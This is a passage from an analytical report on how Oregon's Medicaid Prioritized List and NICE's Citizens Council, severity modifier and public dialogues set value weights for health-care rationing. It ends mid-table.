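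The weights also lowered the priority of rescue. In 1991 appendectomy was in the top category, for treatments that save a life and restore full health. In 2008 it went into the sixth, with less than half the weight of a vaccination. It can still rank high, because a treatment in a lower category can outscore one in a higher category. If the commissioners gave appendectomy 10 for healthy life, 4 for suffering and 5 for preventing complications, with full marks for effectiveness and need, it would score 40 × 19 × 5 × 1 = 3,800, slightly more than schizophrenia.

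A technical weakness of the formula is that it partly counts effectiveness twice. The score for healthy life already depends on how much better patients do with the treatment than without it, and the commissioners then multiply by effectiveness, so a treatment that works poorly loses points both times.

### Who chose the weights

The commissioners chose the weights. The Oregon Health Authority credits them with the whole method and names no survey, public meeting or jury behind the weights. Maternity care and prevention rank high, which matches what people said at the community meetings of 1990. But those meetings didn't produce the figure the formula needs for how much more prevention should count than treating a fatal disease. The commissioners set that ratio at 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1.

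The low rate of overrides means that the formula agrees with the commissioners, but it is not evidence that either agrees with the public. The commissioners moved a pair by hand when they thought its score did not reflect its importance, so they were checking the formula against their own judgement. If they had chosen the weights to fit that judgement, they would have had few corrections left to make.

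The formula was still easier to check than the method behind the 1991 list, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought another group probably could not reproduce. Because the weights and criteria were published, a patients' group could identify a score it disputed and calculate how changing it would affect the total. For instance, schizophrenia received 0 for vulnerability, although that criterion covers people with debilitating illnesses such as HIV disease or drug dependence. A score of 5 would have raised its total from 3,600 to 4,725.

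Since 2011 a successor body, the Health Evidence Review Commission, has been responsible for the list. The governor appoints its 13 volunteer members and the state senate confirms them (Wilson, 2026, *Notice of Intent*). Five are physicians and two are consumer advocates. The commission meets in public and takes comments, but it is a panel of experts and representatives, not a forum for public deliberation.

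### How the funding line stopped moving

Kitzhaber (2024) traces the design of the list to a budget meeting in 1986. Oregon was about $35 million short, and a legislative committee that Kitzhaber co-chaired closed part of the gap by ending state health coverage for some 4,300 poor people. Kitzhaber remembers being astonished at how easy it was. Months later, back in the emergency room, Kitzhaber treated a man who had lost his coverage in that vote, stopped taking his blood pressure medicine because of the cost, and had a stroke.

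The list was supposed to make such decisions visible. Kitzhaber describes a "firewall" between the commission's ranking and the legislature, which had to answer for what it left out.

For years legislators moved the coverage line up and down with the state budget, according to the Oregon Health Authority. The plan covered 565 of the list's 696 entries (81%) when it opened in 1994, and 498 of 692 (72%) in 2012. These shares are only a rough guide to how much coverage shrank, because the commission kept reorganising the list and some entries cost far more than others.

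In 2012 the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid, barred Oregon from moving the line if the change would reduce benefits. The federal terms, quoted in *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* (Sandoe, 2025), fixed the line between chronic sinusitis, just above it, and a group of diseases of the cornea, just below it. The line's number has since changed, to 470 of 641 in 2026, but legislators have not moved the line itself.

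The freeze is consistent with an agreement that Kitzhaber, by then governor, had made with the Obama administration that year. Oregon received $1.9 billion over five years to set up coordinated care organisations, local bodies that manage care for the plan's members within a budget. In return, it promised to slow the growth of Medicaid costs per member from 5.4% to 3.4% a year without reducing benefits or eligibility, which left little room to use the line to save money.

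Kitzhaber now writes that the list was "never intended" to contain costs. The 1989 law did leave legislators with little else to cut when money ran short, so his claim makes more sense if he means that the list's purpose was to make them take responsibility for cuts. But the line seems to have lost that role even before the freeze. When Kitzhaber describes the $3.5 billion deficit of 2011, he names two ways to balance the Medicaid budget without new revenue, and neither involves moving the line. The state could drop tens of thousands of people or cut payments to providers by nearly 40%.

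### Children leave the list

Federal law entitles children on Medicaid to all medically necessary treatment, meaning treatment that a particular child needs and that evidence supports. Oregon's agreement with the federal government had long let the state limit this entitlement, but Oregon gave up that exemption in February 2022. The Oregon Health Authority's *OHA announces intent to modify waiver request* (2022) attributes the decision partly to "clear feedback" from advocates and children's organisations during a public consultation.

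Since 2023 the plan has had to cover medically necessary treatment for everyone under 21, regardless of where the treatment ranks, Hathi and Sandoe (2026) told legislators in *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*. More than half of Oregon's children are on the plan, according to Templeton (2026) in *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts*.

Here members of the public did change how the list could be used, through an open consultation. Organised groups could point to an existing legal right, and nobody had to say how much a child's treatment should count against an adult's.

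### The federal terms of 2022 and what they forbid

For adults, the list depended on a waiver of a federal rule on the "amount, duration and scope" of benefits. The rule requires a state to provide enough of each service it covers for the service to achieve its purpose. CMS granted Oregon the waiver in 1994. When CMS renewed Oregon's programme in September 2022, it required the waiver to end by 1 January 2027 and the plan to follow the ordinary rules after that.

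On 23 December 2025, Emma Sandoe, Oregon's Medicaid director, asked CMS whether Oregon could move the whole list into its state plan, the document in which each state sets out its Medicaid coverage. If not, she asked whether the plan could contain a ranked list with no funding line, or at least an unranked list.

CMS refused all three in January 2026. It said that Oregon would have to describe its coverage service by service, as other states do, and that medical necessity criteria belonged in manuals for doctors and patients. Oregon could still use the list to guide those criteria, and the state could decide which treatments were medically necessary, provided that patients could appeal. In reply to a question from Sandoe, CMS also confirmed that the state and the care organisations would have to stop basing coverage on a treatment's position relative to the line.

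The authority then told legislators that Oregon had to drop both the funding line and the ranking. CMS's answers clearly rule out the line but are less clear about ranking. CMS objected to denials based on rank and to putting the list in the state plan, but not to ranking itself. The difference is small in practice, because a ranking that cannot affect coverage has little use. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) also quoted CMS as confirming that Oregon could no longer "make coverage and denial decisions based on the ranked position" of a pair. That wording comes from a follow-up question that Sandoe sent on 20 January, although CMS had already agreed with the substance.

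The Oregon Health Authority published its draft phase-out plan in April 2026. Treatments above the coverage line will count as medically necessary and stay covered. The commission has also reviewed the 171 lines below the coverage line and identified the treatments that meet the state's definition of medical necessity. The Oregon Health Plan (OHP) will cover these from January 2027. They include treatment for allergic rhinitis, physical therapy for chronic pelvic pain and surgery for foot ulcers in patients with diabetes. The authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* also lists treatments for fibromyalgia and tension headaches.

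Wilson reports that these changes are projected to raise the fixed payments to care organisations by 0.7%, which suggests that the coverage line was no longer rationing much care. According to Sandoe, other states would refuse most of the care below the line as unnecessary anyway.

### The dispute over the phase-out

The list's defenders thought the authority was giving up too much. Kitzhaber argued in 2024 that CMS's letter to Oregon did not require the state to stop using the list to design its benefits. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List*, from COHO, an association of coordinated care organisations, says the authority had at first indicated that the list would continue under the state plan.

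They also feared what would replace it. No other state decides its Medicaid benefits through a public ranking. Kitzhaber writes that drug companies elsewhere press the Medicaid director in private until the director gives in. Jeanne Savage, chief medical officer of one care organisation, worried that politicians would decide what to cover. Amy Burns, who works at another care organisation, said the list had controlled costs and kept coverage the same across the state.

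The authority answered that most of the system would remain. The commission would still review evidence in public and write the criteria, and no member would lose a benefit. If Oregon kept the line, it could lose federal money.

In August 2025 the Oregon Health Authority set up a working group to advise on the change. The authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records a vote of six to two, with three abstentions, in favour of keeping the list in the state plan "if possible". All six supporters came from organisations that manage care for the plan, five from coordinated care organisations and one from a dental organisation. The opponents came from Disability Rights Oregon and the Oregon Law Center, a legal aid group. The commission's representative abstained.

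This split is not surprising, because an organisation paid a fixed amount per member benefits from a clear statement of what it need not provide, while disabled people and legal aid clients are more likely to be the ones appealing against a refusal.

HB 4003, a bill to align state law with the federal terms, had a hearing on 3 February 2026 but did not pass. The authority had already told legislators that it would go ahead under its existing powers, while warning that a mismatch between state and federal law could cause trouble when patients appealed.

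Kitzhaber's reading was reasonable in 2024, and CMS's later answers partly support it, since the commission can still decide which treatments the evidence justifies. But Oregon's list was unusual in letting the state refuse a treatment that works because others mattered more. Sandoe's example was acupuncture for tension headaches, which may be medically necessary but which Oregon did not cover, for lack of money. CMS has ruled out refusing such care because of its rank.

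### Numbers, law or politics

The quality of the numbers seems to have had little to do with this outcome. In 1992 the federal government had criticized the telephone survey behind the list, but in its 2026 answers CMS discussed benefit categories, medical necessity and appeals, and did not mention the weights. CMS would have refused even if the weights had come from a well-run citizens' jury, because it objected to denying care by rank.

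Federal law was the immediate cause, but it does not explain the timing. The rule on amount, duration and scope was already an obstacle in 1994, when the Clinton administration waived it, and the waiver lasted through five presidencies. In 2022 Oregon, CMS or both became unwilling to continue the exception, but it is not clear which. Kitzhaber writes that the authority and CMS agreed on the change and that nobody had explained what problem it would solve, whereas the authority says CMS told Oregon to make it.

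Politics therefore explains the end of the coverage line better than the text of the law does. The 2012 bargain had already taken away the legislature's power to save money by moving the line, and in 2022 the state gave up its power to limit children's care. By the time CMS ended the waiver for adults, the line was fixed and excluded only a small amount of care, and few people outside the care organisations had much reason to defend it.

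### The position in late 2026

The funding line remains at 470 until 31 December 2026. The Oregon Health Authority planned to send CMS its state plan amendments by 1 October, and the 90-day CMS review would then end by 30 December. The draft text in the authority's *Notice of intent* (2026) replaces the Prioritized List with "clinical coverage criteria".

Oregon is losing its ranking just as it needs to cut spending. Federal cuts passed in 2025 have left a $421 million gap in its Medicaid budget for 2027 to 2029, and the state expects the gap to double in the following two years. Governor Tina Kotek asked an 18-member group of insurers, hospitals, unions, officials and others to find savings without removing people from the plan. Templeton reports that the group met in private and produced more than 40 options but did not agree on which to choose.

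Ending dental care for adults would save about $88 million, and a 2% cut across the state's Medicaid budget would save $168 million. Either would be blunter than moving a funding line. The dental cut would remove valuable and trivial treatments alike. The flat cut would leave others to decide what to drop, and it could reduce payments to doctors, which the 1989 law was meant to prevent.

The Governor's Advisory Group on Medicaid Sustainability seems to have noticed the problem. Its final report says that standards of medical necessity are "not a tool for system-level prioritization" and that relying on them alone avoids the question of how to make trade-offs with limited money. It urges Oregon to define a core Medicaid benefit and have the commission set coverage priorities. *Governor's Sustainable Medicaid Funding Advisory Group Workgroup Meeting Notes* (Griffith, 2026) records a member's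 warning that without the list, judges hearing appeals will end up deciding what is medically necessary.

Kotek was up for re-election in November. *Oregon is hundreds of millions short in Medicaid funding* (Templeton, 2026) reported that, as of late October, neither she nor her main challenger, Christine Drazan, had explained in detail how to close the gap.

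## The NICE Citizens Council and its votes on severity, the cost threshold and discounting

Oregon asked its residents about their values in a single round of hearings, meetings and phone calls, and its commissioners then set the numbers for more than thirty years. NICE wanted a group it could consult repeatedly, so in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, explained in a foreword to the Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) that NICE's experts were qualified to judge the science but had "no special legitimacy" to impose their own values on the people who use the health service and pay for it.

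### Members, meetings and reports

NICE barred doctors, nurses and representatives of patients' groups and lobbying organisations from the Council, and paid members £150 a day. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported these terms and the first complaints. Members served for three years, with a third leaving each year, and as a group they resembled the population of England and Wales. At first they met twice a year for three days. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016) describes a reduced schedule of one two-day meeting a year.

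Topics usually came from NICE's committees when their work raised a question of values. Meetings ran much like those of a citizens' jury, and members filled in short questionnaires that tracked their opinions. NICE published a report of each meeting for comment, and its board then decided what to do with the conclusions.

The board put what it accepted into *Social Value Judgements*, a statement of principles for the committees that appraise treatments. The first edition, in 2005, had 13 principles, according to *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton 2019), a study based on 32 policy documents and eight interviews. The 2008 edition had eight. Under one of them, committees must not decide on costs and benefits alone. Under another, NICE should give reasons if it rejects a treatment costing less than £20,000 per QALY, or accepts one costing more than £20,000 to £30,000. These figures, the only ones in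 the eight principles, came from NICE's 2004 methods manual, not from the Council.

Mike Stone of the Patients Association called the Council a "toothless tiger" because it would have no say on individual treatments. Rawlins replied that NICE carried out 30 to 40 appraisals a year, many of which needed scientific judgement, and could not afford a council for each. This was a fair answer, but it meant that the Council's members never had to accept or reject a particular drug at a particular price, and people in that position can go a long time without saying what price is too high.

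### Severity of illness, early 2008

NICE's methods guide had given every QALY equal weight, whoever received it. The guide's reason was that there was no consensus on any other weighting (quoted in Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011, *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*). Twenty-six Council members met for two and a half days from 31 January 2008 to consider whether severe illness should count for more.

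NICE asked its Citizens Council whether NICE committees should take severity into account and, if so, how. The committees could take it "into consideration" alongside the evidence on cost and effectiveness, or NICE could build it into the calculation of the QALY as a severity weight.

The briefing paper came close to suggesting a numerical weight for severity. It compared a treatment that raises patients' quality of life from 0.4 to 0.5 with one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. Both add 0.1, but the first is a 25% improvement and the second is 12.5%. If gains were measured as a percentage of the starting point, the sicker patients' gain would count twice as much. NICE did not ask the council's members whether two to one was about right.

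In the first vote, 20 members said severity should count, three said it should not and three were unsure. Only six were ready to choose between changing the QALY and leaving severity to the committees' judgement, and they split three to three. After Peter Littlejohns, NICE's clinical and public health director, explained the difference again, 11 members voted, five for changing the QALY and six for leaving severity to the committees. By the last morning, the vote was 24 to 2 that severity should count, and none of the 24 wanted it included in the QALY.

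An incident on the first day probably had some influence on the members' views. Joanne Lord, a technical adviser to NICE, had every member anonymously fill in the EQ-5D questionnaire about their own health. The version then in use offered three answers on mobility: no problems in walking about, some problems, and confined to bed. A member who used a wheelchair thought the question made no sense for someone like her. Her score was below zero, which on this scale means a state worse than being dead, but the other members could see that she was cheerful and had no wish to die.

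Lord answered that the scores are meant for whole populations and that such a broad questionnaire will describe some people inaccurately. Susan Bennett, a patient representative on a NICE committee who also used a wheelchair, then told the Council that her own score was barely above zero. She asked how many of the 3,000 people whose judgements were used to produce the scores had been disabled. In 1992 the US government had made much the same objection to Oregon's telephone survey.

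One member noticed that a more accurate score might harm Bennett, because a treatment would have less room to improve it. That is true of treatments that improve quality of life, but the low score harms Bennett when a treatment prolongs life, because at a score of −0.1, ten more years of life count as a loss of one QALY.

Of the 26 members, 23 voted that the questionnaire needed fixing. A severity weight multiplies the questionnaire's results, including any errors in them, though this was not an argument against severity weights themselves.

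The members gave three main reasons for keeping severity out of the calculation.

**Double counting.** Lord had told the Council that the QALY already allows for severity to some extent, since it takes a bigger improvement in health to move from 0.8 to 0.9 than from 0.2 to 0.3. John Cairns, a health economist who sat on a NICE appraisal committee, replied that measuring the size of a gain is different from deciding how much society values it. Cairns had the stronger argument. However the scale was made, an unweighted QALY counts a measured gain of 0.1 the same for everyone, so adding a severity weight would not count severity twice.

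Council members feared that a more complicated QALY, and the decisions based on it, would be harder to understand. Yet anyone can check a published multiplier, whereas a committee that takes severity "into consideration" may not itself know how much severity affected its decision. The members recognised this problem and urged committees to state how much weight they had given to severity, but Cairns warned that by the time a committee has reached a hard decision, it has little energy left to explain it.

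The argument that a formula would be too rigid was the most persuasive of the three, because the members had found severity so hard to define. Their list of factors included life expectancy, distance from perfect health, the side effects of treatment, and conditions that carry a stigma, such as incontinence. NICE had no agreed definition either. Unlike a formula, a committee can weigh a feature of an illness that nobody thought of in advance.

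The members were more divided over severity weights than their vote against them suggests. Several times they showed interest in counting a move from 0.2 to 0.3 for more than a move from 0.8 to 0.9, which is what a severity weight does. They also considered giving committees a numerical scoring system for severity, but many came to doubt it, and one compared it to "trying to nail down jelly".

The members had also heard mostly from sceptics. Cairns said he would leave the QALY alone. Rachel Baker, an economist who had surveyed the public for NICE, tentatively thought weighting premature. Speakers from a cancer charity and the National Patient Safety Agency opposed it. Ann Bowling, a researcher on quality of life, came closest to supporting it, speculating that building in severity might reduce the QALY's bias against older people. The swing from five supporters of a weighted QALY to none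 is therefore good evidence that the members listened, but much weaker evidence that informed citizens reject weights, because different witnesses might have produced a different vote.

### Fifteen reasons to pay more, November 2008

Ten months later NICE asked the Council when it should recommend a treatment costing more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Two of the 29 members present thought it never should. The NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) reports how the other 27 voted on 15 circumstances that might justify doing so.

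| Circumstance | Votes out of 27 |
| --- | --- |
| The treatment is life-saving | 24 |
| The illness results from NHS negligence | 23 |
| The treatment would prevent more harm in future | 23 |
| The patients are children | 22 |
| The treatment will have a major impact on the patient's family | 22 |
| The illness is extremely severe | 21 |
| The treatment will encourage scientific and technical innovation | 21 |
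| The illness is rare | 20 |
| There is no alternative treatment | 19 |
| The treatment will have a major impact on society at large | 16 |
| The patients are socially disadvantaged | 13 |
| The treatment extends life | 10 |
| The condition is time-limited | 9 |
| The illness results from corporate negligence | 2 |
| The stakeholders are highly persuasive | 0 |

These votes measure how many members accept each reason for paying more, not how much more they would pay. They therefore can't be used as weights to conclude that saving a life matters 2.4 times as much as extending one.

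The show of hands is compatible with members being willing, on average, to pay more for extending life than for saving it, the reverse of the order in the table. Suppose that the 24 members who accepted life-saving treatment as a reason would go up to £35,000 per QALY for it, that the ten who accepted life extension would go up to £100,000 for that, and that members who did not accept a reason would stop at £30,000. The average limit would then be about £34,000 for saving life and £56,000 for extending it, while the median would be £35,000 for saving life and £30,000 for extending it.

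A committee also cannot add the votes up. A drug for children with a rare, extremely severe illness and no alternative treatment meets four of the circumstances, each of which received at least 19 votes. The votes don't show whether the drug deserves four premiums or one, because the members voted on each circumstance separately and the reasons overlap. For example, a severe illness in a child is very likely to have a major impact on the family.

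The counts also depend on how the ballot is designed. In May 2009 NICE asked the Council what makes a medical innovation valuable, and each member picked three features from a list of 11. The Council's *Health Innovation and Value* (2009) reports 26 votes for increasing quality of life and nine for saving your life. Six months earlier, saving life had come top. The May question was different, and the limit of three choices forced members to leave out things they cared about, so the lower ranking probably doesn't mean they had come to value saving life less.

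In the November vote, by contrast, members could approve as many circumstances as they liked without giving anything up. A majority approved ten of the 15. At the severity meeting, members had dropped the idea of "special circumstances" because anyone making a case to NICE would find one, and this list had much the same problem. According to RxComms' *Is it time for NICE to revise its threshold?* (2009), NICE had until then gone above £30,000 only four or five times. The same article quotes Alan Maynard, a health economist involved in setting up NICE, who thought more generous limits for some patients were unfair to the rest. If the ballot had shown members what other patients would lose for each exception, they might well have approved fewer.

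The members wrote that it was still uncertain which factors should count and "what weight they should carry", but they hoped the pattern of votes would give committees some guidance.

In January 2009, after protests over its rejection of several cancer drugs, NICE told its committees that they could give extra weight to life-extending treatments for patients expected to live less than about two years. Charlton reports that this raised the effective limit for such treatments to £50,000 per QALY, and that NICE never offered an empirical or theoretical basis for the criteria. NICE's board was not due to receive the Citizens Council's report until May. Only ten of the 27 Council members had accepted life extension as a reason to pay more, although they were voting on life-extending treatment in general and might have felt differently about dying patients.

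### Discounting, November 2011

The order of events was similar when NICE asked the Council about the discount rate. Charlton traces that question to a drug for osteosarcoma, a rare childhood cancer. Discounting the children's future decades of life at 3.5% helped push the drug's cost per QALY above the usual limit, and NICE provisionally refused it. After public criticism, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5% for health benefits when a treatment restores health substantially and the effect normally lasts at least 30 years. It consulted the Council several months later.

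If a child lives 60 more years in full health, those years count as about 25 QALYs at a discount rate of 3.5% and about 39 at 1.5%. For these patients, lowering the rate has the same effect as multiplying their QALYs by nearly 1.6.

A majority of the NICE Citizens Council accepted discounting as legitimate in *How Should NICE Assess Future Costs and Health Benefits?* (2011). Most members also accepted the three components of the standard rate: the risk of catastrophe, economic growth and people's preference for having things sooner. But many doubted the Treasury's 2% figure for growth, given the state of world markets at the time.

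Most members agreed that NICE should sometimes depart from the 3.5% discount rate for health benefits. They mentioned treatments with early costs and long-lasting benefits, treatments that cure or bring a very large gain, and, with less agreement, treatments for children. But members were reluctant to draw up a definitive list. They wrote that choosing which rate to use in which circumstances was "beyond our competence" and that the committees would know when a different rate was appropriate.

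Council members were surprised that discounting can undervalue prevention. Experts assured them that most public health measures are so cheap that discounting seldom changes a decision. The members still thought it odd, and recommended that if discounting ever did put a public health measure at a disadvantage, NICE should do whatever was needed to reach a "common-sense conclusion". They didn't specify a discount rate that would prevent the results they wanted NICE to avoid.

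### Were the members unable to set numbers, or did nobody ask?

The discounting report is the best evidence that lay people cannot set numbers like these, because the Council's members said so. The abandoned scoring system for severity is further evidence.

Researchers with several years and far larger samples could not settle on a severity weight either, so it is hard to blame the Council's 26 members for not producing one in a weekend. NICE and the Department of Health funded two research teams that surveyed the public's views, and the Council heard their early results at the severity meeting. Both teams finished in 2008. According to Shah and colleagues, the teams concluded that the public probably did want to weight QALYs, but that it remained uncertain how to develop the weights.

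NICE did not ask the Council for numbers. It asked *whether* severity should count and by which procedure, and *in what circumstances* to exceed the threshold. Its other questions were similar. *Ultra orphan drugs London, November 2004* (NICE Citizens Council, 2004) reports that 16 of 27 members thought the NHS should consider paying premium prices for drugs for very rare diseases under certain conditions, four would have paid whatever was required, and seven wanted no special treatment. The members ranked the conditions, with severity first, but their conclusions include no price. In 2007 the Council considered measures to prevent medical errors and proposed a "sliding threshold limit". Its report (NICE Citizens Council, 2007) lists factors that should move the limit, such as the severity of the likely injury and the cost to carers and bereaved relatives, but does not suggest how far they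 should move it.

The nearest thing to a numerical result came from a warm-up exercise. In June 2006, at a meeting on health inequalities, each member received three credits to spread over seven health programmes. Watts (2006), in *Inequalities in Health*, the report of that meeting, records the totals:

| Programme | Credits | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug education in schools | 22 | 30% |
| Sex education before pupils become sexually active | 20 | 27% |
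| Smoke alarms in council houses | 11 | 15% |
| Community programme for overweight children | 9 | 12% |
| GPs asking every patient about smoking | 8 | 11% |
| Training bar staff to prevent excessive drinking | 4 | 5% |
| Television advertising for sunscreen | 0 | 0% |

The members managed to divide a budget before lunch on the first day. When the facilitators asked what had guided their choices, only five members said they had wanted to reduce inequality. Most had backed whatever they expected to work best. Their division of the credits therefore combined a value judgement with a guess about effectiveness, for which they had little evidence. NICE would have had to separate the two before it could use the shares as weights.

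That meeting also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. NICE asked the members to choose between improving everyone's health, even if the gap between social groups widened, and concentrating on the most disadvantaged. They chose the disadvantaged by 15 votes to 10, with one undecided. Before the vote, some members had objected that NICE's original wording seemed to mean taking resources from better-off people, and NICE agreed to change it. At least three members said the wording would affect their choice. If three of the 15 had switched, they would have reversed the result to 13 to 12.

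On balance, the record suggests that nobody asked the members for numbers, rather than that they were incapable of giving them. NICE could have asked in a form that needed no economics, such as how many people a programme would have to save 30 years from now to be as good as saving 100 people today. An answer of about 156 implies a discount rate of 1.5%, and an answer of about 281 implies 3.5%. A person trade-off between mild and severe illness would have given a severity weight. The members might have disagreed wildly or refused to answer, as some people do in surveys, but it would have been a test. The Council's record includes no such test, so it cannot show that its members would have produced sensible figures.

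NICE may have had a good reason to use surveys to look for weights and the Council to discuss principles. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither method is enough alone, because surveys do not examine people's reasons and small groups may miss some points of view. But NICE did not combine the two. The surveys did not settle the weights, and the Council did not revisit the numbers with better questions.

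### Influence and end

*Reframing citizen deliberation* (2022), a chapter in a book on the Council's first years, describes the Council's aim as bringing ordinary citizens' voices into the centre of a governing body's work. The Council did influence NICE's principles, but loosely. Charlton found that committees took *Social Value Judgements* seriously as ethical guidance, and that it left them considerable freedom. None of the document's eight principles mentions severity by name, although the Council had suggested adding something about it.

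The board did not always follow the majority, either. In 2004, 20 of 27 Council members were willing to pay more for at least some drugs for very rare diseases. In the 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements*, NICE nevertheless told committees to evaluate such drugs "in the same way as any other treatment". NICE later reversed this position without the Council's involvement. From 2017, its programme for very rare diseases used a limit of £100,000 per QALY and gave QALYs up to three times their normal weight for the largest gains. Charlton found no stated basis for these weights and cites them, along with the rules on dying patients and discounting, as examples of NICE replacing broad principles with specific numerical rules of unclear origin.

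These rules made decisions more consistent, as Charlton acknowledges, but they left committees less room for the kind of judgement the Council had wanted. They also made the Council's work less relevant. Several of Charlton's interviewees suggested that committees no longer regularly consulted *Social Value Judgements*.

The Council's last report, on the use of anonymised care records, is dated November 2015. In March 2016 Haslam still described the Council as active, and said NICE was using the Council's 2014 report on fairness and efficiency to update *Social Value Judgements*. Three years later Charlton found that the Council had not met since 2015 and that the 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements* was still the latest. The Council seems to have lapsed, and neither Charlton nor Baker and colleagues mention a public decision to close it.

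NICE has since set up NICE Listens, a programme that recruits a new sample of the public for each topic instead of keeping a standing council. Participants still learn about the issue, question experts and make recommendations to NICE's executives and board. One topic NICE has chosen is how to value health gains in severe disease, the question the Council voted on in 2008, 24 to 2.

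## Who set NICE's severity weights and its new cost threshold

In January 2022 NICE adopted a formula for severity, although its Citizens Council had voted against one in 2008. The formula, called the severity modifier, multiplies the QALYs a treatment adds by 1, 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much health the patients stand to lose.

Severity here means the future health that patients will lose even with existing care. NICE measures it in two ways. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, after discounting. The proportional shortfall is the same loss as a share of the QALYs patients could have expected without the disease. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight.

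| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 95% or more |

A young patient who could have expected 22 QALYs and will now get 3 loses 19 QALYs, or 86%. The percentage earns a weight of 1.2 and the absolute loss earns 1.7, so the higher weight of 1.7 applies. An old patient who could have expected 8 QALYs and will get 0.3 loses only 7.7, but that is 96%, so the weight is also 1.7. The absolute measure alone would deny extra weight to most older people. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculate that from about the age of 62 people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left to lose.

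### An average inherited from the end-of-life rule

The severity modifier replaced NICE's end-of-life rule, which had raised the limit to about £50,000 per QALY for treatments that extended dying patients' lives, equivalent to a weight of about 1.7. When NICE reviewed its methods, it found limited evidence that society places special value on extending life near its end, and better evidence that people want severe illness in general to get priority. This evidence supported giving severity extra weight but didn't establish how much.

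NICE based the size of its severity weights on its own past decisions. According to NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), the new scheme had to be "opportunity cost neutral", meaning it should displace no more care elsewhere in the NHS than the old rule had. Anything more generous would have needed the health department's agreement. Analysts reviewed 364 decisions from 2011 to 2019, worked out how severe each condition was, and chose cut-offs and weights that kept the average weight per decision about the same.

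The match also holds in a larger set of 464 past decisions. The old rule covered 81 of them, while the new rule would have given 38 a weight of 1.7 and 136 a weight of 1.2.

Old rule: (81 × 1.7 + 383 × 1) ÷ 464 = 1.12

New rule: (38 × 1.7 + 136 × 1.2 + 290 × 1) ÷ 464 = 1.12

But this arithmetic fixes only the average weight. With the same cut-offs, NICE could have kept the average at 1.12 by giving all 174 severe cases a weight of 1.31, or by using weights of 1.1 and 2.1 instead of 1.2 and 1.7. Other cut-offs would have allowed more combinations. NICE presumably kept 1.7 as the top weight because the old rule had used it.

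An equal average weight does not guarantee equal spending either. Wailoo and colleagues call the method a "pragmatic simplification" because it treats every decision as equally costly, so a drug for 200 patients counts as much as one for 20,000.

NICE also maintained that extra weight should be an exception, but 174 of the 464 decisions in its own design data, or 37%, would have qualified for it. In practice, the modifier applied to 32 of the 91 decisions that NICE made between January 2022 and July 2024, or 35%, about twice the share under the old rule. This wider reach meant less weight for some treatments for dying patients. Of the 22 decisions that would have met the old end-of-life criteria, seven received a weight of 1.7, 14 received 1.2 and one received no extra weight. NICE still recommended the treatment in 20 of the 22.

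In September 2024 NICE staff advised the board not to change the modifier. They proposed to monitor the average weight and to investigate if it fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

### How a weight of 1.7 changes the price

Suppose a new drug gives each patient two extra QALYs. At a limit of £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range until April 2026, NICE could accept an extra cost of £60,000 per patient. With a weight of 1.7, the two QALYs count as 3.4:

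3.4 × £30,000 = £102,000

The patient still gains only two QALYs, so the NHS pays £51,000 for each. With a weight of 1.2, it would have paid £36,000 for each. If the NHS could have bought health elsewhere at £30,000 per QALY, then endorsing a weight of 1.7 means accepting that other patients lose 3.4 QALYs so that this patient can gain two.

The limit on cost per QALY also rises in steps. For a condition that takes 94% of patients' expected health, and fewer than 18 QALYs, the limit is £36,000. At 95% it is £51,000, so a company whose drug treats a condition near the boundary has good reason to argue over one percentage point.

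### The NICE Listens dialogue of 2025

In May 2025 NICE commissioned a research company, The Social Agency, to find out what members of the public thought of all this. The company recruited 30 people, using quotas for age, ethnicity, income and other characteristics, and paid them up to £375 each. They met in four workshops between July and September, two online and two in person, for 10 hours in total. Seven dropped out, three of them because the topic did not interest them, and the other 23 finished all four workshops.

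The facilitators explained opportunity cost with LEGO. A base represented the NHS budget, and the bricks that completely covered it represented treatments. To add a new brick, someone had to remove another. Adding a larger brick, which represented a more expensive treatment with the same benefit, meant removing several.

At the second workshop, participants questioned four experts, including one who gave the drug industry's view. Another, Allan Wailoo, argued that a QALY should count the same whoever receives it. At the third workshop, participants met two members of NICE's committees and then role-played a committee.

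Most participants thought severity should count, many of them from the start, usually because they wanted to help those in greatest need. A minority objected that extra weight was unfair to people with milder illnesses. Participants generally preferred the severity modifier to the end-of-life rule because it could help a wider range of patients, but they disliked how often the modifier still went to drugs for incurable cancer. Some assumed that dying people would rather have palliative care than a few more weeks. That assumption needs checking with dying patients, whom the organisers did not expect to take part in such a demanding process.

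Learning about opportunity cost changed the discussion more than anything else NICE describes. Hardly any participants had known that a new treatment brings no extra funding. Once they understood this, many became less comfortable with giving extra weight to severity and wanted NICE to reserve it for highly effective treatments. Some wanted NICE to get the most health for the money, while others thought it unfair that people should lose care because their condition was less severe. Participants were surprised, and often frustrated, that NICE cannot tell which services will shrink when it approves a drug. Some thought NICE could not make an ethical decision without knowing this.

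The facilitators' wording may have pushed in the same direction. Their script for the third workshop described the modifier as a way to fund treatments that were otherwise impossible to fund "without bending the rules". But the point about a fixed budget is true, and a survey that leaves it out will tend to make it seem that extra funding for some patients takes nothing from others.

### Four treatments and their scores

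In the committee exercise, 24 participants individually gave each of four hypothetical treatments a priority score before discussing the treatments as a group or seeing any prices.

| Condition | NICE's weight | Average score | Reasons participants gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1.7 | 8.0 | It affects very young children |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.2 | 7.6 | Severe pain; the treatment is close to a cure |
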